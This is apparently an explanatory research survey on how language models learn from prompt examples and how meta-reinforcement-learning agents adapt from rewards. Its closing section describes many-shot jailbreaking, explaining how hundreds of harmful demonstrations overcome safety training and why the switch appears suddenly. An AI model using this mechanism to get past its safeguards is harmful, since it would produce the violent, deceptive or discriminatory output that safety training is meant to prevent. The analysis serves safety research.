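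Induction heads may still be needed during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while none changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that the simpler induction heads help the more capable function-vector heads to form.

### Function vectors

If the examples leave behind a summary of the task, it should be possible to take that summary out of one prompt and put it into another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this as follows:

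1. Run the model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might come with "short". The model now often fails.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
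4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and Todd and colleagues used only ten of them to build function vectors. These ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the prompt's examples. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

They then added the vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers, while the model processed prompts that had either examples with shuffled answers or no examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

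| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector reproduces. The antonym vector also worked in a sentence that looks nothing like the prompts it came from. With the vector added, GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

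The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the last layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the later layers rather than containing the answer itself. The model must therefore already be able to produce antonyms. Hendel and colleagues independently found much the same thing in 2023 and called their version a task vector.

A transplant shows that the vector is enough to start the task, but a model might normally do the task some other way. Yin and Steinhardt's removals are partial evidence that models do rely on these heads, since few-shot accuracy fell sharply without them on tasks that weren't used to find them. Still, the vectors only partly reproduce the effect of a real prompt. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared the probabilities that a model gives to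 each answer with 30 examples in the prompt and with a vector in their place. Across four ways of extracting the vector, accuracy tended to be lower the further these probabilities diverged from those of the real prompt. A correction that varies with the question brought the probabilities closer and raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. The examples evidently do more than add one fixed vector to every question.

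Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tried to find how much of a model's internal vector carries the effect of the examples. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all shared one factual relation, and corrupted versions in which the examples were inconsistent. They then copied part of the model's 4,096-dimensional vector from the intact prompt into the corrupted one. Copying only 68 to 73 dimensions (calculated directions, not individual entries in the vector) restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the rest restored none. Copying the same part from a prompt about another relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

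Tang and colleagues warn that a transplant like this can change a model's behaviour through a part of the network that the model does not ordinarily use. They tried to rule this out with random sets of directions of the same size, which had little effect. They do not claim to have found the whole circuit, but for tasks of this kind, a very small part of the model's internal state probably determines which one it performs.

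### Attention as a gradient step

Function vectors call up procedures that a model already has. Under the third account, a model could fit a new rule to its examples by using its attention layers to carry out the inner loop's gradient descent inside the activations.

Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. An ordinary learner might fit a line of slope $w$, starting from $w = 0$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-\sum_i x_i y_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i$. The prediction is then

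$$\hat{y} = w x = \sum_i \eta\, y_i\,(x_i x)$$

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so its output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. If the key is $x_i$, the value is $\eta y_i$ and the query is $x$, the output becomes $\sum_i \eta\, y_i\,(x_i x)$. This is the prediction that a gradient step would have given, but the layer produces it without changing any weights. Further layers can take further steps by working on the remaining errors.

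For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and $\eta = 0.2$, the gradient step sets the slope to $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6. The attention layer computes the products $x_i x$, which are 3 and 6, and outputs $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. If the second label is wrongly given as −4, both methods predict −3.6. The step size $\eta$ is part of the trained weights, so the outer loop determines how strongly the layer responds to examples, just as it determined $u$ in the two-weight model.

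Von Oswald and colleagues gave this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They also trained a linear attention layer from random weights on randomly generated regression tasks, and its predictions were nearly identical to those of one gradient step. This was the account's most important experiment because it showed that training can produce the construction without anyone building it by hand.

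It is much less clear that large pretrained models work this way. Most of them use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average of its values. In the example above, a softmax head with values 2 and 4 would return about 3.9, and no choice of keys or queries could raise its output above 4. Other layers could make up for this, but the exact equivalence no longer holds.

The two kinds of attention also learn differently. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed how a single attention layer learns to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. With softmax, the copying pattern appeared suddenly once there were about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, the layer first learned to attend to every token equally, and then the copying pattern emerged gradually. Results about linear attention therefore need checking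 before anyone applies them to ordinary language models.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent more directly in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. In the open model LLaMA, they found that order affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently, and that the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They also objected that the supporting experiments had used networks trained specifically to do regression from examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Von Oswald's result shows that transformers can learn from examples by gradient descent, but nobody has shown that GPT-3 or its successors do this when they complete an antonym prompt.

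### Examples as evidence about the task

In the Bayesian account, the examples are evidence about what kind of document the model is reading. If $Z$ stands for the examples and $c$ for a possible task, often called a latent concept, the probability of an answer $y$ to a new question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, Z) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\; p(c \mid Z)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer if the task is $c$. The second factor, the posterior, is the probability of that task given the examples. Kwon and colleagues write the sum as an integral because tasks may vary continuously.

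Suppose a mail program has only two rules for judging whether an email is urgent, a plumber's and a law firm's. An email about a flooded kitchen has a 95% chance of being urgent under the plumber's rule and a 10% chance under the law firm's. If the two rules are equally likely to apply, the program estimates a 52.5% chance that the email is urgent. If five sorted emails raise the probability of the plumber's rule to 90%, the program's estimate rises to 86.5%. The program had both rules from the start, and the examples changed only how much each one counts.

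Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Consecutive sentences in a real document usually share a topic and a style, so a model that infers these from the beginning of the text predicts the rest better. Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents, each with its own hidden concept, and trained small language models on them. The models became capable of in-context learning even though none of the training documents resembled a few-shot prompt, which puts unrelated examples in a row.

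The account's weakness is that it describes what a model outputs and leaves open how the model computes it. Different methods can produce the same outputs. Take the line-fitting example again, and assume that before any data the slope has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise in the labels also has variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

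A gradient step with $\eta = 1/6$ gives the same slope, so both methods predict 5 for an input of 3. With a third pair, (3, 6), the Bayesian estimate of the slope becomes 1.87, while the same gradient step overshoots to 4.67. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart only by varying the prompt. On Tang and colleagues' linear tasks, Bayesian inference always agrees with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, if the regression's penalty matches the noise. So some of the apparent disagreement between accounts comes from describing the same calculation in different ways.

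Another difficulty is that almost any behaviour can look Bayesian under some prior assumption about which tasks are possible. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reduced this freedom by fixing the list of regression tasks used to train a transformer. With a short list, the transformer behaved as if only those tasks existed. Above a certain number of tasks, it could solve new ones almost as well as ridge regression, which allows for any slope. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour "non-Bayesian", but it is Bayesian under a broader prior. With more training tasks, the model behaved as if a wider range of tasks were possible, and this change matters more for safety than whether the calculation counts as Bayesian.

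### When wrong labels hardly matter

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) gives surprising evidence that examples select a task. Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely fell. It depended more on whether the prompt showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

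This is hard to explain if the model is fitting a rule to the pairs. In the gradient example, a single wrong label changed the prediction from 6 to −3.6. The Bayesian account explains it easily, because a list of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" points to sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong, and the model can already classify sentiment.

The effect is weaker when there are more possible answers. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on questions it had answered correctly when given proper examples. It got 39.1% right when the answers in the examples were shuffled, and 5.5% with no examples. Shuffled answers therefore gave about a third of the benefit of correct ones, and about half in the largest Llama 2 model. Shuffled French words still show that the answer should be in French, but not that it should be a translation, as correct pairs do.

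Both results fit Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning. Good performance with random labels shows that task recognition can be enough, but it doesn't rule out that the model sometimes learns from the pairs.

One implication for safety is that examples do not need to contain correct information to change what a model does. They may only need to show which familiar task the prompt belongs to.

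### Why next-word training produces the ability

In-context learning lowers the loss in next-word training wherever the context predicts the next word better than the weights do. Repetition makes the next word easier to predict from the context, and rare items are hard to predict from the weights alone. For example, a model cannot learn the surname of a family in a new novel from other texts, but it can find the name on the previous page.

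In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In-context learning emerged when characters came in bursts, with several of the same kind in one sequence, and when there were many kinds that each appeared rarely. With only a few common kinds, the networks tended to store the labels in their weights. Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones, and training data with this skewed distribution let a network both learn in context and store labels in its weights.

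The third condition is a diverse range of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had found for regression. A network that sees only a few tasks can memorise them all, so it can do well in training without learning a method for new ones. Riopelle and Moon's monkeys likewise benefited from varied practice.

### How the accounts fit together

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the accounts are partly compatible. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences made from ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one. The number of tables used in training, $K$, measured the diversity of tasks.

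The network could predict the next symbol in two good ways. It could count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any table. Or it could work out which of the $K$ tables the sequence came from and use that table's probabilities, stored in its weights. The second way predicts well after fewer symbols, but it fails on tables the network has never seen.

The network learned to recognise the tables when there were fewer than about 94, and learned to count, using an induction head, when there were more. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables (the upper figure is extrapolated), enough further training made it switch from counting to recognising tables, and it lost its ability to deal with new ones.

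The method the network used at the lower boundary depended on which circuit formed first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which table was in use, the boundary rose about tenfold.

Their analysis also explains why the induction head appears abruptly. Its first half attends to the previous symbol and its second looks for a match, and each is nearly useless without the other. The two-weight model had the same problem, since $u$ had no effect on its output while $v$ was 0. Small statistical regularities in the data slowly strengthen both halves until they begin to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops sharply.

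The recognition circuit works without an induction head. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into a single vector, and the last MLP combines the vector with the current symbol to make a prediction. The vector behaves like the ones found in language models. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the vector from a sequence produced by table B into a sequence produced by table A, the network's predictions followed table B. Further tests suggested that the vector represents the probability of each table given the sequence so far, which is the Bayesian posterior, $p(c \mid Z)$.

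In this network, the Bayesian account and the task-vector account describe the same process. The network infers the task from the examples, as the Bayesian account describes, and stores the result in a task vector. The induction head is a separate mechanism that the network uses when there are too many tasks to store. Gradient descent remains the least certain of the four accounts for pretrained language models, although it may be correct for transformers trained on regression.

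A two-layer model with ten symbols is much simpler than a language model, and no one knows how many "tasks" ordinary text contains. In large models, the heads that matter most for few-shot prompts carry function vectors. This looks more like the recognition circuit than the counting one, but it does not prove that large models only recognise tasks. When Gibson and colleagues gave a simplified version of the recognition circuit a large enough vector and a sufficiently diverse set of tables, it predicted well on new tables too. So finding a task vector in a model does not show whether the examples selected an old behaviour or taught a new one.

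Recognising a stored table required a shorter sequence than estimating a new one. Similarly, a language model should need fewer examples to reproduce a behaviour it picked up in training than to learn a new one. A short prompt is therefore more likely to bring out an existing behaviour than to teach a new one.

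## How does a meta-reinforcement-learning agent change its policy after a few rewards?

Unlike a language model given examples in a few-shot prompt, a meta-reinforcement-learning agent has to collect its own evidence by acting in an unfamiliar environment and observing which actions bring reward. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far. Its weights are fixed after training, so a reward can affect its later actions only through its memory.

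### A memory that outlasts the episode

In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same design: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In RL², the agent is a recurrent network. At each step it receives the state of the environment, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag showing whether the episode has just ended. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as one walk through a maze. The network combines these inputs with its memory $h$ and then picks an action:

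$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $d$ the end-of-episode flag and $\theta$ the weights. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to the start of the maze but keeps its memory, $h$. The software clears $h$ only when the agent moves to a new maze. An agent that finds the target at the end of the left-hand corridor in the first episode can therefore go straight there in the second.

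In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total reward over all $N$ episodes in the same environment:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r_{n,t}\right]$$

(Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards slightly.) During training, the outer loop uses reward to change the weights, and the network also receives reward as an input. After training, reward serves only as an input, and the agent depends on it completely. When Wang and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents without the reward input, those agents did no better than chance on any of the bandit tasks.

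### Why early exploration pays

A bandit is a set of levers, or arms, each with its own hidden rule for paying out. Wang and colleagues gave an agent five pulls on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid only 0.55 on average, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5.

With only one pull, the eleventh arm would be the worst choice, because it pays 0.55 on average and an ordinary arm pays 1.4. Over five pulls, using the eleventh arm first and then pulling the arm that pays 5 four times earns an average of $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until one pays 5 earns an average of 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the arm that pays 5 every time. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best,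 searched the ordinary arms instead.

The sum over episodes in $J(\theta)$ has the same effect. A poor first episode lowers the agent's total reward little if it improves the ones that follow. In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, the agent saw only camera images and had two episodes in each maze. Its successful paths averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, though occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. When it was given three more episodes than in training, its paths took 43 to 44 steps, so it kept most of the gain but improved no further. The second path was as short as the first or shorter 92% of the time in the small mazes, and 71% of the time in mazes larger than any in training.

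### How much one reward counts

Take a bandit with two arms, one of which pays a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so before the first pull it should give each arm a 0.5 chance of being the good one. If the first pull pays, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

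A second reward from the same arm raises this probability to $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)$, or about 0.988, so two rewards are enough for near certainty.

How much one reward changes the agent's belief depends on the task distribution used in training. If the arms in training had instead given rewards with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, one reward would move the belief that the arm is good only from 0.5 to 0.55, and a second would move it to 0.60. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the arm is good and the probability that it is bad. Each reward adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to the log odds in the first bandit and $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ in the second, so it takes about eleven rewards in the second to match one in the first.

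With only these two arms, the agent should pull whichever has the better record, however strong its belief that the arm is better. The strength of the belief matters once there is another option, such as a third arm that always gives a reward of 0.52. If one pull remains after a single reward, the agent trained on 0.9 and 0.1 expects 0.82 from the rewarded arm and pulls it again. The agent trained on 0.55 and 0.45 expects 0.505 and takes the certain 0.52. It would choose the rewarded arm only once that arm's rewards exceeded its failures by five.

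An agent keeps this weighting in new environments, where the weighting may be wrong. An agent trained on arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be 90% sure it had found the better arm after one reward, even if the actual probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45. It would also respond as strongly to a faked reward as to a real one.

Wang and colleagues tested such mismatches by training agents on one kind of two-armed bandit and testing them on another. Agents trained on arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25, did about as well on arms of 0.6 and 0.4 as agents trained on those. This fits the calculation, since the best choice of arm is the same in all three bandits. But training on 0.6 and 0.4 transferred poorly to the easier bandits, probably because the rewards were so noisy that the outer loop failed to find the best policy. Mismatches did more fundamental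 harm when the arms were independent. In all of the bandits above, a failure on one arm is evidence that the other is better, and agents that had learned to rely on this link did worse on bandits without it.

The agent can also change how much weight it gives each reward as it plays. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the payout probabilities changed slowly in some games and quickly in others, and the agent could infer which kind of game it was in only from its rewards. Its choices were consistent with a higher learning rate in the fast-changing games, where old rewards predict new ones poorly.

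A reward can even make an agent less likely to repeat the action that earned it. In the "two-step task", which neuroscientists use to study planning, the first action leads to one of two rooms. Action 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and room B 25% of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent chooses action 1, lands in room B, and gets a reward. Room B now has a 0.9 chance of being the better room. Action 2 is more likely to lead back there, and would earn a reward 66% of the time, compared with 34% for action 1. Wang and colleagues' agent switched to action 2 in such cases, although the algorithm that trained its weights did no planning of this kind. The inner loop can follow a different learning rule from the outer loop, so knowing how developers trained an agent is not enough to predict how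 it will respond to its next reward.

### How close these agents come to the best possible policy

A Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest possible average reward on a given task distribution. Researchers can compute or approximate this policy for some bandits. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index policy, which scores each arm from its record so far and pulls the highest-scoring one. The table shows average total reward when each arm's payout probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

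| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The Gittins index is optimal when play never ends and later rewards count for less, so another strategy can do slightly better in short games. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, RL² did clearly worse than the index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate recorded games played with the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance, so the network could represent a good enough policy but the outer loop had not found it.

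Laskin and colleagues later extended imitation with *algorithm distillation* (2022). They trained a transformer to predict the actions in long records of other agents' learning, from their first unskilled attempts to their final performance. Because the agents improve over the course of each record, a model that continues the record also improves, without any change to its weights.

According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), for a meta-trained agent to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, its network must be expressive enough and training must find the global optimum. RL² training did not find that optimum on the hardest bandit problem it was tested on. Training was also unreliable when Wang and colleagues rebuilt Harlow's monkey experiment with pairs of photographs on a simulated screen. With the best settings, only 43% of training runs produced agents that always chose the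 rewarded photograph from the second trial onwards, even with photographs they had never seen.

The Bayesian description seems accurate when training succeeds. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied prediction and bandit tasks simple enough that the optimal policy was known. The trained agents behaved like the optimal ones, and their computations were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other. This supports using the belief calculation above to predict how a few rewards will change a well-trained agent's policy, but it doesn't settle whether such an agent has an objective of its own.

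### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The same training method also applies in rich three-dimensional worlds, where nobody can compute the optimal policy. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used a simulated world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close. The software can hide some of the rules, so the agent has to find them by experiment.

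During training, the Adaptive Agent (AdA) had between one and six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. AdA used a transformer instead of RL²'s recurrent network, and the single-player version had 353 million parameters. Training lasted 100 billion steps and drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most of these were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the training software kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

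On 1,000 new tasks of the same kind, extra attempts raised AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. It kept improving for up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as it had in training. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects made them disappear. AdA spent its first attempts trying combinations, and after finding the right one, it collected those objects more and more directly. By the eighth attempt, it did almost as well as a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. Although AdA was trained for several attempts, it did as well on the first as an agent trained only on single attempts.

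The team also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved at about the same rate from one attempt to the next, although the human players complained of lag, so their absolute scores may be too low. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely arises in the training world. AdA operates on a much larger scale than the bandit agent, but it too adapts quickly to what its task distribution made likely.

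Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks outscored agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two model sizes. Larger models also made better use of experience. Across transformers of 6 million to 265 million parameters, increasing size improved performance more after many attempts than on the first. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention gave it most of the transformer's performance.

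Hoppmann and Scholz point out two practical limits of agents like AdA. Meta-training these agents takes a lot of computing power, and they require observations to have the same dimensions in every task. An agent that reads and writes text largely avoids the second limit, because text can describe a puzzle, a shop or a kitchen.

### Language agents that write down what went wrong

A pretrained language model can already read a record of its own attempts, but it may not use the record well or take risks early to learn something useful. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a method called LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to do both.

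In LaMer, the model has up to three episodes at a task and always starts from the same position. If it fails, the software tells it so and asks for a written reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The reflection and the record of the attempt then go into the prompt for the next episode. This text plays the part of $h$ in RL². The weights change only during training, when each action in episode $n$ gets credit for what happens later:

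$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \gamma\, g^{(n+1)} + \gamma^2 g^{(n+2)} + \dots$$

Here $g^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come within episode $n$, and $g^{(n+1)}$ and $g^{(n+2)}$ are the rewards of the next two episodes. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and 10 points for a success, a failed first attempt earns about 6 points if the second succeeds, or 3.6 if only the third does. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the failed attempt nothing. Training also rewards the reflection, based on the result of the episode that follows it.

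Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods they tried. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method solved in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, a game about avoiding hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, within three |
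|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than the ordinary agents on the first attempt at two of the three tasks but better on all three by the end, as expected of an agent that explores first. Some of its lead comes from an uneven comparison, because the ordinary agents had no memory of their earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave them the same records and reflections, LaMer's lead shrank from 12 to 8 points on Sokoban and from 19 to 14 on MineSweeper. On Webshop it grew slightly, to 15.

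Success within three attempts is also an imperfect measure of learning. If all MineSweeper boards were equally hard, an agent with a 44.1% chance on each of three independent tries would solve 82.5% of them at least once without learning anything. LaMer's agents did vary their moves more than ordinary agents, so variety may account for part of the rise. But what the agents could read about their earlier attempts also mattered. On Sokoban, agents that trained and played with only their written reflections, a few sentences of advice, solved 56.4% of puzzles, while agents with only the full records of their attempts solved 34.8%.

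A person can check a written reflection, unlike the activations of a recurrent network, but it may still be a poor account of what the agent has learned. In one MineSweeper reflection that Jiang and colleagues include, the model contradicts itself by recommending a cell because it touches no opened cells and then saying that it touches an opened cell marked 2.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed what the training rewards. If $R_n$ is the result of episode $n$ and $R_0 = 0$, MAGE rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before, and the improvements add up to the result of the last:

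$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_N$$

By this measure, two losses followed by a win score the same as three wins. In practice MAGE also discounts later episodes, which leaves some weight on the first. Even so, its agents started slowly. On Sokoban they solved 40.6% at the first attempt and 77.3% by the end, and on Webshop they rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode. GiGPO finished at 71.9% on Sokoban and 79.7% on Webshop. Accepting a slow start for a better finish makes sense in a game or a puzzle, but it would be a bad choice where early mistakes do lasting harm, because the objective gives the agent little reason to avoid them.

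MAGE also trains the agent against a range of opponents, so the agent has to work out from earlier games how its current opponent plays. At noughts and crosses, it won 67.2% of its games against a search program, while GiGPO won 41.4%. At a simplified form of poker, MAGE and GiGPO did equally well.

These are the developers' own results, and the two groups disagree about LaMer. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than GiGPO on Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%), whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that it did much better. Both groups used Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting. The advantage of meta-RL for language agents evidently depends on such details.

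LaMer and MAGE kept part of their advantage on tasks outside their training. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested them on two others. LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles with more boxes or mines than in training, though the performance of both fell. MAGE, trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, solved 46.1% of those with three. All these new tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and their rewards matched the stated goals, so the results provide little evidence about how such an agent would respond to rewards for something its developers did not want.

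## How many examples does it take to outweigh safety training, and why is the change sudden?

Before safety training, a language model learns from a lot of text that its developers would not want it to imitate. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely, but it may not remove the ability to write them, and a long prompt can hold hundreds of examples that make them more likely. The number needed to produce a harmful answer depends on how unlikely that answer was before the examples and how much each example raises its likelihood. Ordinary safety training seems to change the initial likelihood much more than the effect of each example.

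### The many-shot power law

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave safety-trained models prompts containing up to hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour. The jailbreak worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time, and its effect grew with the number of demonstrations, following a power law.

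*Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its study, gives results for the company's model Claude 2.0 with up to 256 demonstrations. With only a handful, the model usually still refused. Beyond a certain number, harmful answers became steadily more common in all four categories tested: violent or hateful statements, deception, discrimination, and regulated subjects such as drugs and gambling.

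If $p(N)$ is the probability of a harmful answer after $N$ examples, the simplest form of the power law is

$$-\ln p(N) = C\,N^{-k}$$

The left side is the model's loss on the harmful answer, which falls as that answer becomes more likely. $C$ is the loss after one example, and $k$ sets how fast the loss falls. With $C = 4$ and $k = 0.5$, the loss halves whenever the number of examples quadruples, and the probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.02 after one example to 0.37 after 16 and 0.78 after 256. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the loss is a straight line with slope $-k$.

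With more examples, Claude 2.0 also improved at harmless tasks, following the same kind of power law. This suggests that the harmful demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning rather than a special flaw. That makes the problem harder to fix, because users want models to learn from their examples.

Anthropic also reported that larger models often needed fewer demonstrations, and suggested that this is because they tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks. If so, better in-context learning would make a model more useful but also make its safety training easier to outweigh.

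### Evidence against a starting point

The power law describes the trend but doesn't explain it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived a similar trend from the Bayesian account, in which examples are evidence about the kind of text the model is reading. They considered only two possibilities, that the model behaves in its usual way or that it behaves as the examples do. The model's "belief" in the second possibility is the probability it gives to answers like those in the examples.

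By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour are its log odds before any examples plus the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, as each reward did for the bandit agent, $N$ examples would add $N$ times as much as one. Earlier experiments had found that later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues raised $N$ to a power below 1:

$$\text{log odds} = b + \gamma N^{s}$$

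Here $b$ is the starting log odds, which safety training should make strongly negative, and $\gamma$ is the evidence from the first example. The exponent $s$, which Bigelow and colleagues write as $1-\alpha$, sets how quickly further examples lose force. The two possibilities are equally likely when the log odds are zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/s}$$

The table shows two imaginary models with $\gamma = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. The second has had more safety training, so its starting log odds are lower.

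| Examples | Log odds, $b = -4$ | Probability | Log odds, $b = -8$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.0025 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 12 | over 0.999 | 8 | over 0.999 |

In the formula, the log odds rise smoothly, and each example adds a little less than the one before. The change looks sudden because the same increase in log odds can have a small or large effect on probability, depending on the starting point. Raising the log odds from −8 to −4 adds less than two percentage points to the probability, but raising them from −2 to 2 takes it from 12% to 88%.

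The lower starting point also gives testers less warning. The first model goes from 0.12 to 0.88 as the number of examples increases ninefold, from 4 to 36. The second does so with less than a threefold increase, from 36 to 100. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see the second model misbehave less than 2% of the time and might well conclude that it was safe.

Without examples, the second model is less than a fiftieth as likely to misbehave as the first, but it reaches the same point with only four times as many examples. Training that lowers only $b$ therefore delays the change without preventing it. A long enough delay would still protect the model if the required examples did not fit in its context window, but according to Anthropic, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models a little over a year later. With $s = 0.5$, keeping the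 crossover outside a window 250 times as long would require starting log odds about 16 times as far below zero.

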